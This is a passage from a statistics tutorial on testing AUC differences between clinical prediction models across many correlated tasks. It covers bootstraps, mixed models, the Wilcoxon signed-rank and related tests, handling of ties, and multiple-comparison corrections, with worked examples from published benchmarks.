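An error that all tasks share does not add to the spread between them, as the comparison of bootstrap designs showed. On average the observed variance is σ²(1 − ρ), which for ρ = 0.01 is 1% below σ². The plain task bootstrap and the t-interval both rely on this observed spread, and for the 2,000 tasks both give an interval of about 0.0001 to 0.0019. Allowing for the correlation widens the interval to −0.0030 to 0.0050.

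The Wilcoxon signed-rank test fails for the same reason. Its null distribution assumes that the signs of the per-task differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. In a study of only the ten hospital-admission tasks, EveryQuery would win all ten, and the two-sided p-value would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. But the ten results are so correlated that they amount to roughly one independent comparison, so one model would probably win all ten even if the two were equally good overall.

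Weak correlation has a similar effect when there are many tasks. If the 2,000 differences are normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the variance of the Wilcoxon statistic is about 20 times the value used in the test. A test at the 5% level would then give a significant result in about two-thirds of studies comparing equally good models.

### Estimating the correlation from patients

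A patient bootstrap that uses the same draw for every task can reveal the part of the correlation that comes from sharing patients. Let V₁ be the variance of a single task's difference across rounds, averaged over the tasks, and Vₘ the variance of the mean gain across rounds. Rearranging the formula for the variance of a mean gives:

ρ = (N × Vₘ / V₁ − 1) / (N − 1)

If, across rounds, the difference on a typical task has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the mean gain over 2,000 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.005, then ρ is 0.027 and N_eff is 36. If the patients were the only source of error, researchers could use 0.005 as the standard error without calculating ρ.

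*Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) follows this approach for 221 findings on CT scans, recomputing the average AUC over all findings in each of 1,000 shared resamples of 2,223 patients. The method also works when tasks share only some patients. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) compares ways of choosing example patients to show a language model, across 11 cancers. Of its 5,514 test patients, 152 belonged to more than one cancer cohort, and the researchers resampled those patients jointly across cohorts.

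A patient bootstrap holds the trained models fixed, so its estimate of ρ leaves out the correlation that comes from a shared training run.

### Resampling groups of tasks

To generalize to tasks beyond those tested, researchers can resample whole groups of tasks instead of single ones. The groups could be chapters of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) or families of drug assays with related protein targets. Each bootstrap round draws groups with replacement and keeps every task in the chosen groups, so related tasks stay together in the resample.

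Resampling families of related tasks instead of individual tasks can change the conclusion. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares systems that answer business questions from a database, using 80 test tasks generated from 10 template families. The researchers' system had a success rate 0.237 higher than a larger model's. Resampling tasks gave an interval of 0.112 to 0.375 for this difference, while resampling families gave −0.125 to 0.562, which includes zero. The researchers had committed to the first interval before the test, so they kept their claim that their system was better, but they warned that the size of its advantage was poorly determined. They also noted that a bootstrap over only 10 families is unreliable.

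The same idea applies to EveryQuery's 100 tasks at the medical centre, where the published mean gain is 0.127. Sorting the tasks by type of outcome gives nine groups:

| Type of outcome | Tasks | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Drug prescriptions | 34 | 0.101 |
| Hospital, emergency and outpatient visits | 15 | 0.007 |
| Heart failure diagnoses | 14 | 0.235 |
| Kidney disease diagnoses | 8 | 0.243 |
| Atrial fibrillation diagnoses | 8 | 0.209 |
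| Laboratory tests | 8 | 0.034 |
| Diabetic complications | 5 | 0.234 |
| Death | 5 | 0.066 |
| Procedures | 3 | 0.160 |

The gains are clearly similar within groups. A *cluster-robust* standard error allows for this. For each group, it adds up how far the tasks' gains lie from the overall mean, and then combines the squares of the nine totals:

SE = √[G / (G − 1) × Σ R²] / N

where G is the number of groups and R is a group's total. A group whose gains are all too high has a large R, while in a group of unrelated tasks the deviations mostly cancel. Here the standard error is 0.031, compared with 0.011 for independent tasks. With the t-multiplier for nine groups, the 95% interval is 0.055 to 0.198, while the published one is 0.105 to 0.148. The 100 tasks are worth about 13 independent ones. EveryQuery is still clearly ahead, but the size of its advantage on other kinds of outcome is much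 less certain than the published interval implies.

Grouping doesn't always make a difference. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that program games, has 84 tasks built on 11 shared game worlds. The correlation between tasks in the same world averaged zero, and allowing for the grouping made standard errors only 6% larger. These figures are for each model's own success rate and may not hold for differences between models.

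The main limitation of a group-level bootstrap is the number of groups. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines leaderboards in which tasks from the same code repository may be easy or hard for all models at once. Its bootstrap multiplies all the deviations in a group by one shared random number. One leaderboard had 12 groups and another had 3, so the researchers treated the results only as a stress test. Uneven group sizes are also a problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) covers 1,428 diagnosis tasks, with 181 in the circulatory chapter and 3 in the pregnancy and childbirth chapter. Resampling chapters would leave out all 181 circulatory tasks in about a third of rounds.

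There is also usually some correlation between tasks in different groups. Diabetes damages the kidneys and the heart, so tasks in three different chapters can share many of their positives.

### Removing near-duplicates

A simpler remedy is to keep one task from each set of near-duplicates, or to average the differences within each set. Pollet and McDermott's rule for generating tasks avoided many duplicates by limiting how often a code or event category could appear.

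Researchers can also remove highly correlated tasks from an existing list. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares 16 AI systems on many benchmarks, adds tasks to a set one at a time and keeps the correlation between any two tasks' scores below 0.7. This procedure kept about 70% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, but only a few in HumanEvalFix, a coding benchmark.

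Thinning correlated tasks changes what the mean gain measures as well as its precision. Keeping only one of EveryQuery's ten hospital-admission tasks raises the mean gain from 0.127 to 0.135, because the gains on those ten tasks are below average. Thinning also leaves moderate correlation. If the gains on 100 remaining tasks still had a correlation of 0.3, their mean would be only about as precise as the mean of three independent tasks. Like weights and minimum case counts, the tasks to keep should be chosen before seeing the results, and the choice can be based on the tasks' definitions and shared positives.

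### Mixed models

A *mixed model* keeps all the tasks and estimates the correlation within groups. It treats each per-task difference as the sum of three parts:

difference = μ + group effect + task effect

Here μ is the average gain, tasks in the same group share a group effect, and each task has its own task effect. Fitting this to EveryQuery's nine groups by comparing the variation between and within groups gives standard deviations of about 0.090 for the group effect and 0.077 for the task effect. The gains on two tasks from the same group then have a correlation of 0.58.

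The estimate of μ is 0.142 with a standard error of 0.032, higher than the plain mean of 0.127. The model gives each group nearly equal weight because further tasks from the same group add little information, so the 34 prescription tasks get 12% of the weight instead of 34%. This weighting suits a claim about new types of outcome, but a researcher who wants the average over the original list should keep the plain mean and widen its interval.

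Mixed models, like group resampling, need enough groups to estimate the group effect. With nine groups, the estimate of the group effect's standard deviation is rough. An error common to all the groups would become part of μ.

### Reading a p-value from dependent tasks

Some studies have too few groups for any adjustment to be reliable. *TabOmics*, from November 2026, has 46 tasks, but different measurements from the same cancer share patients and labels, and two files contain the same 72 people. Counting each cancer or dataset once within its benchmark leaves at most 18 separate sets of samples, and some may still overlap.

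Because the tasks are correlated, the researchers treat their p-values as "summaries of consistency across tasks" rather than "tests over independent cohorts". They also point out that the Holm correction does not correct for this dependence.

This reading matters for the paper's closest comparison. With eight predictions averaged per task, its model beat the much larger TabPFN-3.5 on 32 of 46 tasks, with a median difference of 0.0011 and a corrected p-value of 0.034. That p-value is close enough to 0.05 that the result could easily lose significance if the effective number of tasks were 18 or fewer. The difference was not significant on any of the three benchmarks alone.

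### Cross-validation folds

Counting correlated results as independent is also a common mistake within a single task. In ten-fold *cross-validation*, researchers split the patients into ten parts, or folds. For each fold, they train a model on the other nine and test it on that one. Comparing two methods this way gives ten differences in performance. The test patients are different each time, but any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, so the ten differences are correlated.

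Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed 210 studies from prominent journals that used statistical tests on cross-validation results to compare models. In 204 of them (97%), the test assumed independent folds. The most common tests were the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

They then measured false positive rates in simulations. They made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same share of labels in each, choosing the cases independently. Models trained on the two copies had the same expected performance, so a valid 5% test should have found a difference at most 5% of the time. Averaged over 420 scenarios, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test found one about 19% of the time with one run of ten-fold cross-validation. With 30 repeated runs the rate was 77%, because each repeat adds ten apparent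 observations but no new patients. DeLong's test on the individual cases also gave too many false positives, with rates of 21% and 77% on the one dataset where they tried it.

The formula for correlated tasks explains most of this. If J fold differences have an observed variance of s², then σ² is about s² / (1 − ρ), and the variance of their mean is:

Var(mean) = s² × [1/J + ρ / (1 − ρ)]

One set of folds is enough to estimate s² but not ρ. The *corrected resampled t-test* assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in each test fold, which is 0.1 for ten folds. The bracketed term is then 0.211 instead of 0.1 for a single run, and 0.114 instead of 0.003 for 30 runs. With ρ = 0.1, the formula implies that the uncorrected t-test has a false positive rate of about 15% for a single run and 74% for 30 runs, close to the simulated rates.

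Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP that estimates ρ instead of assuming it. It splits the patients into two random halves, cross-validates within each half and repeats the split many times. The two halves share no patients, so the gap between their results shows how much independent results vary. SHARP kept false positives close to 5% and detected real differences at least as often as the other valid tests. However, each model trains on less than half of the data, and this can change which method is better. Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small datasets.

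In a study with many tasks, dependence between folds adds to the dependence between tasks. Ten folds on 1,741 endpoints would give 17,410 differences, all from the same patients, so the folds should be combined within each task before any test across tasks. *TabOmics* averages 505 folds into 46 per-task means, while Steinfeldt and colleagues pooled the test predictions from all 22 centres and computed one C-index per endpoint.

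## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test on per-task differences

Researchers usually test per-task AUC differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It uses the sign of each difference and the rank of its absolute size, but not the size itself. One extreme task therefore can't decide the result, but the test can favour the model with the lower mean AUC.

### The procedure

For two models, A and B, the steps are:

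1. Subtract B's AUC from A's on every task.
2. Drop the tasks where the difference is exactly zero, and let N be the number left.
3. Rank the differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to N for the largest. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
4. Add up the ranks of A's wins to get R⁺ and the ranks of its losses to get R⁻. The two always total N(N + 1)/2.
5. Take the smaller sum, T, and work out how often chance alone would give a value at least that small.

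The table applies steps 1 to 3 to two models on the ten generated NWICU tasks of Pollet and McDermott.

| Task | MEDS-Tab-large | MEDS-EIC-AR | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet order, 3 days | 0.8764 | 0.8813 | −0.0049 | 1 |
| Intravenous magnesium, 14 days | 0.7966 | 0.8049 | −0.0083 | 2 |
| Patient transfer, 7 days | 0.9131 | 0.9036 | +0.0095 | 3 |
| Oral potassium, 14 days | 0.7879 | 0.7768 | +0.0111 | 4 |
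| Heparin injection, 3 days | 0.8589 | 0.8429 | +0.0160 | 5 |
| Total bilirubin, 7 days | 0.8522 | 0.8349 | +0.0173 | 6 |
| Death, 90 days | 0.8770 | 0.8549 | +0.0221 | 7 |
| Pulse oximetry, 180 days | 0.9021 | 0.8597 | +0.0424 | 8 |
| Immature granulocytes, 30 days | 0.8020 | 0.7591 | +0.0429 | 9 |
| Portable chest X-ray, 731 days | 0.7838 | 0.7243 | +0.0595 | 10 |

MEDS-Tab-large wins eight tasks and loses the two with the smallest differences, so R⁺ is 52 and R⁻ is 3. If chance alone determined the signs, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. In five of them the losing ranks add up to 3 or less: no losses, a single loss at rank 1, 2 or 3, or losses at ranks 1 and 2. Five mirror-image patterns are as extreme in the other direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/1,024, or about 0.0098.

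With many tasks there are too many patterns to list by hand, but the distribution of T becomes close to normal. Rank k adds k to R⁺ with probability 1/2, so it contributes k/2 to the mean of R⁺ and k²/4 to its variance. Summing over all the ranks gives:

z = [T − N(N + 1)/4] / √[N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24]

Here z is (3 − 27.5) / 9.81 = −2.50, which gives an approximate p-value of 0.013, a little above the exact one. With only ten tasks, the exact p-value is easy to compute and preferable.

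### Symmetry around zero

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so that a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. This is true if the two models are interchangeable, because A − B then has the same distribution as B − A. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the models are not interchangeable.

Concluding that A is better on average also requires assuming that the differences are symmetric around some centre, which need not be zero. The mean and median are then equal, so the test applies to both. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) warn in *Time for a Change* that without symmetry the test has the wrong false positive rate when it is used to test for a median of zero. Strictly, an analyst should test for symmetry first, but Benavoli and colleagues point out that hardly anyone does and that passing such a test would not prove symmetry.

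Their own comparison of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a refinement called AODE on 54 datasets shows how skewed real differences can be. Their per-dataset results give AODE a mean accuracy lead of 1.9 percentage points but a median lead of only 0.7, because it wins by 10 to 17 points on three datasets. The test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶, and AODE wins on 44 datasets and loses on 8, so every reasonable summary favours it.

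Benavoli and colleagues also write the test statistic in a form that is easier to interpret when the differences are not symmetric. R⁺ is the number of pairs of tasks, including each task paired with itself, whose two differences have a positive average. In the NWICU example, 52 of the 55 pairs have a positive average. In effect, the test checks whether the average gain on two randomly chosen tasks is positive more often than it is negative.

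### From 1945 to tables of clinical tasks

Frank Wilcoxon, a chemist at American Cyanamid, published the signed-rank test in 1945. His paper, *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (reprinted as Wilcoxon, 1992), begins by distinguishing paired from unpaired comparisons, and the test is for paired ones. According to Noether (1992), in *Introduction to Wilcoxon (1945) Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, Wilcoxon wanted something quicker to compute than repeated t-statistics.

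*How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, in *Significance*, notes that replacing the observed values with ranks loses information. When the differences are normally distributed, the Wilcoxon test needs only about 5% more tasks than the t-test to detect the same small shift because of this loss.

The test became standard in machine learning after *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommended it for comparing two classifiers. Demšar had reviewed papers from five years of the International Conference on Machine Learning and found that researchers who tested for significance almost always used t-tests on pairs of methods. He objected that the t-test assumes normally distributed differences when there are fewer than about 30 datasets, and that outliers distort it. He also doubted that a difference of 0.02 on one dataset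 means the same as 0.02 on another. The Wilcoxon test requires differences to be comparable only "qualitatively", which means that larger differences count for more but their exact sizes do not matter.

Demšar wrote about collections of separate datasets, usually well under 30, which he treated as independent. Researchers now apply the same test to many outcomes in the same patients. *PORTER*, for instance, compares a model that reads text descriptions of medical events with one that has a fixed vocabulary of codes. On 74 tasks at SickKids, both models have a mean AUC of 0.884 (p = 0.942). On 36 tasks from MIMIC, the text-based model has the higher AUC on 31, and its mean is 0.823, compared with 0.810 for the other model (p < 0.001).

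The paper correctly describes the null hypothesis as differences "symmetrically centered around zero". But it reports the p-values next to the mean AUCs, so a reader would naturally take the second p-value as a test of the 0.013 gap between means. The distinction makes no practical difference here, because 31 wins in 36 tasks would be very unlikely by chance if the tasks were independent, whatever the size of the wins.

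Muneeb, Ascher and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking end-to-end genotype-to-phenotype prediction workflows across 80 openSNP phenotypes*, report a "significantly higher mean AUC" for polygenic scores than for machine-learning models on the basis of a Wilcoxon test. They predicted 80 traits and diseases from DNA data that volunteers had shared online. For each trait, they compared the best polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, with the best machine-learning model. The polygenic scores had a mean AUC of 71.3 out of 100, against 68.1 for the machine-learning models, and had the higher AUC on 53 traits. The Wilcoxon test gave T = 1,036 and p = 0.0051.

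This direction is probably right for their data, but the p-value doesn't account for two problems. Muneeb and colleagues chose the best configuration for each trait on the same test splits they used to report its AUC. They also chose from about 2,000 configurations on the polygenic side and fewer than 800 on the machine-learning side, so the polygenic side had more chances to get a high AUC by luck.

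The other problem is that half of the candidate traits had 55 people or fewer, with a quarter of those people in each test split. With 14 test cases, moving one person from the top of the ranking to the bottom can change the AUC by more than ten points. Traits this small are likely to produce many of the largest differences, and the Wilcoxon test gives the largest differences the highest ranks, however imprecise they are.

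### Equal means and seven losses

On the ten generated MIMIC-IV tasks, MEDS-Tab-large and the fine-tuned MOTOR network both have a mean AUC of 0.9514. MOTOR nevertheless wins seven of the ten:

| Winner | Size of each win | Total | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large | 0.0069, 0.0068, 0.0039 | 0.0176 | 24 |
| MOTOR | 0.0070, 0.0032, 0.0019, 0.0017, 0.0017, 0.0015, 0.0006 | 0.0176 | 31 |

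MEDS-Tab-large wins three tasks and MOTOR wins seven, but MEDS-Tab-large's wins are larger, so the two models' total gains are equal to four decimals. The rank sums, 24 and 31, favour MOTOR, but the exact p-value is about 0.77, so the difference is not significant. Ten tasks are too few for the test to detect an imbalance like this. If 1,000 tasks had the same mix of differences, the mean gain would still be zero, but z would be about −2.75 and the p-value about 0.006 in MOTOR's favour.

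A very different pair of models can give the same p-value. On the expert-written MIMIC-IV tasks, ICU-XGBoost and MOTOR-LP differ by up to 0.10 in either direction. Ranking those differences, as published, also gives sums of 24 and 31 and a p-value of 0.77. Yet the choice between these two models matters a lot on six of the ten tasks, while the other pair is nearly equal on every task.

### A thousand skewed differences

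With enough tasks, the test and the mean can both be highly significant and point in opposite directions. Suppose that a new model adds a blood test to its inputs. The blood test helps to predict 200 diseases and adds a little noise to the predictions for 800 others. The model gains about 0.02 on each of the 200 and loses about 0.002 on each of the 800. The mean gain is:

(200 × 0.02 − 800 × 0.002) / 1,000 = +0.0024

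The standard deviation of the differences is 0.0088, so the 95% interval for the mean gain is about 0.0019 to 0.0029, well above zero.

The 800 losses are all smaller than the gains, so they take ranks 1 to 800, and the gains take ranks 801 to 1,000. The ranks of the losses sum to 320,400 and those of the gains to 180,100. Under the null hypothesis, each sum has a mean of 250,250 and a standard deviation of 9,136, so z is about −7.7 for the gains. The p-value is about 10⁻¹⁴, against the model with the higher mean AUC.

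The two results differ because ranking shrinks the gains relative to the losses. A gain is ten times the size of a loss, but its average rank is about 900, against 400 for a loss, so it counts only 2.25 times as much in the test. There are four times as many losses as gains, so the losses have the larger rank sum even though the mean difference is positive. If the gains were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the mean difference would rise to 0.038 and z would not change. If the losses were 0.005, the mean difference would be zero and z would still be −7.7.

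Both calculations are correct. The new model is worse on most diseases, and the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive only 36% of the time. But its mean AUC difference is positive, which is what matters to someone who will use one model for all 1,000 diseases and cares equally about each. If the 200 diseases on which the new model is better can be identified in advance, the best choice is to use it for those and the old model for the rest.

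A model can also have a lower mean AUC than another model but a Wilcoxon p-value strongly in its favour, for example if it gains 0.002 on 800 tasks and loses 0.02 on 200. Reporting only this p-value, or printing it beside two nearly equal means, would mislead readers about the model's average performance.

### The sign test, the t-test and the sign-flip test

Three other tests use the same column of differences. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the size of each one.

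The *sign test* uses only the number of wins. If the models were equally likely to win each task, the number of wins in N tasks would follow a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. For eight wins in ten, the two-sided p-value is 112/1,024, or about 0.11. Demšar's quick rule for larger tables is that a model needs at least N/2 + √N wins to be significantly better, which is 532 wins in 1,000 tasks.

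The sign test is weak when there are few tasks, because it counts a win of 0.06 the same as a win of 0.01. With normally distributed differences, it needs about 57% more tasks than the t-test. However, it gives the same result whether performance is measured by the AUC, its logit or d′, because the same model wins each task on all three scales. The Wilcoxon result can change between these scales because the order of the differences can change.

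Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on their own task, to exclude wins that might be luck. Demšar argues against this with an extreme case where algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of 1,000 datasets but never significantly. It is practically impossible for A to win all 1,000 by chance, even though any single win could be luck. Counting only significant wins applies an arbitrary cut-off and discards most of the evidence.

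The *paired t-test* divides the mean gain by its standard error, s / √N, and is significant at the 5% level exactly when the 95% t-interval excludes zero. In the NWICU comparison, t is 3.03 and the p-value is 0.014. The test is sensitive to outliers, and an unusually large gain can even raise the p-value. If MEDS-Tab-large had won the chest X-ray task by 0.50 instead of 0.06, its mean gain would have tripled, but s would have risen sevenfold and the p-value would have risen to 0.22. The Wilcoxon p-value would have stayed at 0.0098, because the largest difference would still have rank 10.

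The *sign-flip permutation test* still uses the mean gain as its statistic but does not rely on a normal curve. It works like the label-swap test on a single task, except that each round swaps the two models on whole tasks instead of single patients, which flips the sign of the difference for each swapped task.

With ten tasks, it is easy to check all 1,024 sign patterns. In the NWICU comparison, 12 of them have a mean at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.012. Only 10 are as extreme under Wilcoxon's test. The other two are the pattern in which the oral potassium task is the only loss, and its mirror image. That loss of 0.0111 is smaller than the two observed losses combined (0.0132), so the pattern's mean is higher than the observed one. But the loss has rank 4, which is larger than the observed losses' rank sum of 1 + 2 = 3, so the pattern is less extreme under Wilcoxon's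 test.

The 74 tasks of *PORTER* would have about 10²² sign patterns. With so many, a large random sample of patterns is enough to estimate the p-value, as University of Wisconsin's *Testing for Differences in Location or Dispersion* explains for comparisons of two groups. The analyst should count the observed pattern as one of the sample so that the p-value is never zero.

Strictly, the null hypothesis of the sign-flip test is also that the differences are symmetric around zero. But with hundreds of tasks, the mean of the flipped differences is close to normally distributed, so the test gives almost the same answer as the t-test even when the differences are skewed. In practice it therefore tests the mean, unlike the Wilcoxon test. The table gives the results of all four tests, with z or t negative when the result is against the first model or the new one.

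| Test | Question about the tasks | NWICU: MEDS-Tab-large and MEDS-EIC-AR | MIMIC-IV: MEDS-Tab-large and MOTOR | 1,000 skewed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Does one model win more than half? | p = 0.11 | p = 0.34 | z = −19 |
| Wilcoxon | Is the average of two random differences usually positive? | p = 0.0098 | p = 0.77 | z = −7.7 |
| t-test | Is the mean gain zero? | p = 0.014 | p = 1 | t = +8.6 |
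| Sign-flip | Is the mean gain further from zero than random signs would put it? | p = 0.012 | p = 1 | z = +8.3 |

All four tests assume independent tasks, so correlation between tasks makes all of them too ready to find a difference.

A paper that reports a mean gain should test the mean, with a t-test or a sign-flip test, or give its interval. A paper that claims a model wins on most tasks should report the win rate and a sign test. The Wilcoxon test is useful for a dozen or so tasks with one or two extreme differences, where the t-test loses power and the sign test has little. Researchers should choose the test before they see the results, as they should the weights and task groups.

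### Rounded AUCs and exact ties

Two models' unrounded AUCs are seldom exactly equal, unless both models rank a small test set in the same way. Published AUCs are often rounded to two or three decimals, which makes some differences exactly zero and others equal in absolute value. Demšar warns against rounding to one or two decimals before the test, because the many ties reduce its power.

For each group of g differences tied in size, the analyst makes a small adjustment, subtracting (g³ − g)/48 from the variance in the formula for z. In the MIMIC-IV comparison, two differences round to 0.0017. Because both are wins for MOTOR, the rank sums are 24 and 31 whichever is actually larger.

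Differences of zero matter more, and there are three common ways to handle them:

- Wilcoxon's method drops them before ranking. This is the default in SciPy.
- Pratt's method includes them in the ranking, where they take the lowest ranks, and then drops them. The other differences keep their higher ranks.
- Demšar's method also ranks them but gives half of their ranks to each model, because a tie is evidence that the models are equal. If the number of zeros is odd, he ignores one.

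Demšar's worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm, one of which has a tuned setting for the smallest allowed leaf. The tuned version has the higher AUC on 10 of 14 datasets and the lower AUC on two. The other two are ties, one of them at a perfect 1.000. Here the method hardly matters:

| Handling of the two ties | Rank sums | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop before ranking (Wilcoxon) | 71.5 and 6.5 | 0.0073 |
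| Rank, then drop (Pratt) | 91.5 and 10.5 | 0.0078 |
| Rank, then split (Demšar) | 93 and 12 | 0.0085 |

The methods can give very different p-values when there are many ties. If the NWICU table had 90 more tasks on which the two models tied exactly, Wilcoxon's method would ignore them and still give a p-value of 0.0098. Pratt's would rank the ten original tasks 91 to 100 and give a p-value of 0.023. Demšar's would give 0.31. Wilcoxon's method is suitable for a question about only the tasks where the models differ, while Demšar's is suitable for a question about all 100.

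Rounding can also remove evidence by turning differences into ties. With AUCs rounded to two decimals, both of MEDS-Tab-large's losses on NWICU become ties. Dropping them leaves eight wins and no losses, with a p-value of 0.0078, which is lower than with four-decimal AUCs. Anyone testing published AUCs should use the most precise version available, often in a supplementary table, and report the number of ties.

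### Estimates to go with the p-value

The *Hodges–Lehmann estimate* is the typical gain that corresponds to the Wilcoxon test. It is the median of the pairwise averages that R⁺ counts, with each task also paired with itself. For the NWICU comparison, the 55 averages have a median of 0.019, which lies between the median difference of 0.017 and the mean difference of 0.021.

The same 55 averages give a 95% interval. With ten tasks, the two-sided p-value is below 0.05 only when T is 8 or less, so the interval runs from the 9th smallest average to the 9th largest. This gives 0.005 to 0.038, close to the t-interval of 0.005 to 0.036. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate and the mean both estimate the same quantity if the differences are symmetric, but they can have opposite signs if the differences are skewed.

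The *rank-biserial correlation* measures how one-sided the ranks are:

(R⁺ − R⁻) / (R⁺ + R⁻)

It runs from −1, if the first model loses every task, to 1, if it wins every task.

| Comparison | Mean | Median | Hodges–Lehmann | Rank-biserial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large minus MEDS-EIC-AR, NWICU generated | +0.021 | +0.017 | +0.019 | +0.89 |
| MEDS-Tab-large minus MOTOR, MIMIC-IV generated | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.13 |
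| ICU-XGBoost minus MOTOR-LP, MIMIC-IV expert-written | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.003 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 skewed differences | +0.002 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.28 |

The rank-biserial correlation, unlike the p-value, does not become more extreme just because there are more tasks. But it measures the consistency of the gain in AUC, not its size. It equals 1 whether a model gains 0.0001 on every task or 0.10 on every task.

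Muneeb and colleagues report a different effect size, r = |z| / √N, where N is the number of non-zero differences. For polygenic scores against machine learning, r is 0.31, which they class as a medium effect, and the rank-biserial correlation is 0.36. With many tasks, r is about 0.87 times the absolute value of the rank-biserial correlation. Its maximum is therefore about 0.87, reached when one model wins on every task, and a reader who expects a maximum of 1 will slightly underestimate the effect. The label "medium" also doesn't show how much the difference varied by trait. The two approaches were within five AUC points of each other on 33 of the 80 traits and more than ten points apart on 30.

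### The smallest possible p-value

The exact p-value cannot be lower than 2/2ᴺ, the value for a model that wins every task:

| Tasks | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

With five tasks, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if one model's AUC is 0.20 higher on every task. The sign test and the sign-flip test have the same minimum p-value. The t-test has no such limit, but it depends heavily on the differences being normally distributed, and five values are too few to check that. Correcting for multiple comparisons, as with the Holm method, raises the number of tasks needed.

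The normal approximation hides this limit by giving five wins in five a z of −2.02 and a p-value of 0.043, which looks significant. Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test appears to rely on a normal approximation too, since it lists five wins in five as significant at the 5% level. It also lists 11 wins in 14 as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.057. With so few tasks, the analyst should request the exact test and check that the software did not switch to the approximation because of ties.

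## Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false positive when two models are equally good. A study of 12 models can run 66 tests, one for each pair, and if all 12 were equally good, these would produce 3.3 false positives on average. With m independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 43% for 11 tests and 84% for 36. Tests that share a model are not independent, which lowers the chance somewhat, but it is still about 70% for all pairs of 12 equally good models.

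The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests. Holding it to 5% gives a 95% chance that none of the significant results is a false positive. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. With this rate held to 5%, a list of 100 significant results will typically contain up to about five false positives.

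### Bonferroni and Holm

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level α by the number of tests m, so a result is significant if its p-value is at most α/m. Multiplying each p-value by m and comparing the product with α is equivalent.

The Holm correction, which Sture Holm published in 1979, relaxes the threshold after each success. With the p-values sorted from smallest (p₁) to largest (pₘ):

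1. Compare p₁ with α/m. If it is larger, stop, because nothing is significant.
2. Otherwise p₁ is significant. Compare p₂ with α/(m − 1), p₃ with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

The adjusted p-value for pⱼ is the larger of (m − j + 1)pⱼ and the previous adjusted value.

To see why Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below α, suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, and consider the first true one that the method rejects, at step j. The j − 1 hypotheses rejected before it were all false, and only m − m₀ are false, so j − 1 is at most m − m₀. The divisor at step j, m − j + 1, is therefore at least m₀, and the threshold is at most α/m₀. So a false positive can occur only if at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value of α/m₀ or less. Each has at most an α/m₀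 chance of this, so the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of these chances, m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

This argument holds even if the tests depend on one another, but each p-value must be *valid*. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a valid p-value as one that has at most a probability c of being c or less when the null hypothesis is true. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2010) generalises the argument to a large class of stepwise methods.

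Holm's method rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, under the same assumptions. On the ten generated NWICU tasks of Pollet and McDermott, MEDS-Tab-large outperforms ten of the 11 other models on every task, so each of those Wilcoxon tests has the smallest possible p-value, 2/1,024 or 0.0020. The p-value against MEDS-EIC-AR, which does better on two tasks, is 10/1,024 or 0.0098.

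Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 11, which gives 0.021. The next nine products are smaller, but an adjusted p-value cannot be lower than the one before it, so Holm raises them to 0.021. Holm multiplies the largest p-value, for MEDS-EIC-AR, by 1 and also raises it to 0.021, so all 11 comparisons are significant. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by 11, which gives 0.107 for MEDS-EIC-AR, so that comparison is not significant.

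### Hochberg and Benjamini–Hochberg

*Hochberg's method* uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. It finds the largest j for which pⱼ is at most α/(m − j + 1), then treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. With α = 0.05 and two p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, neither result is significant under Holm's method because 0.040 is above 0.025, but both are significant under Hochberg's because 0.045 is below 0.05.

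The extra power requires an extra assumption. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) describes Hochberg's method as a shortcut for Hommel's related method, which needs a form of positive dependence between the p-values of the true null hypotheses. This is plausible when one model is compared with many others, since a lucky result for that model helps it in every comparison. It is harder to justify when all pairs are compared, because a lucky result for model B raises the difference B − C but lowers A − B.

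The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls the false discovery rate. It also works from the largest p-value down, but with more generous thresholds:

1. Find the largest j for which pⱼ is at most j × α/m.
2. Call that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

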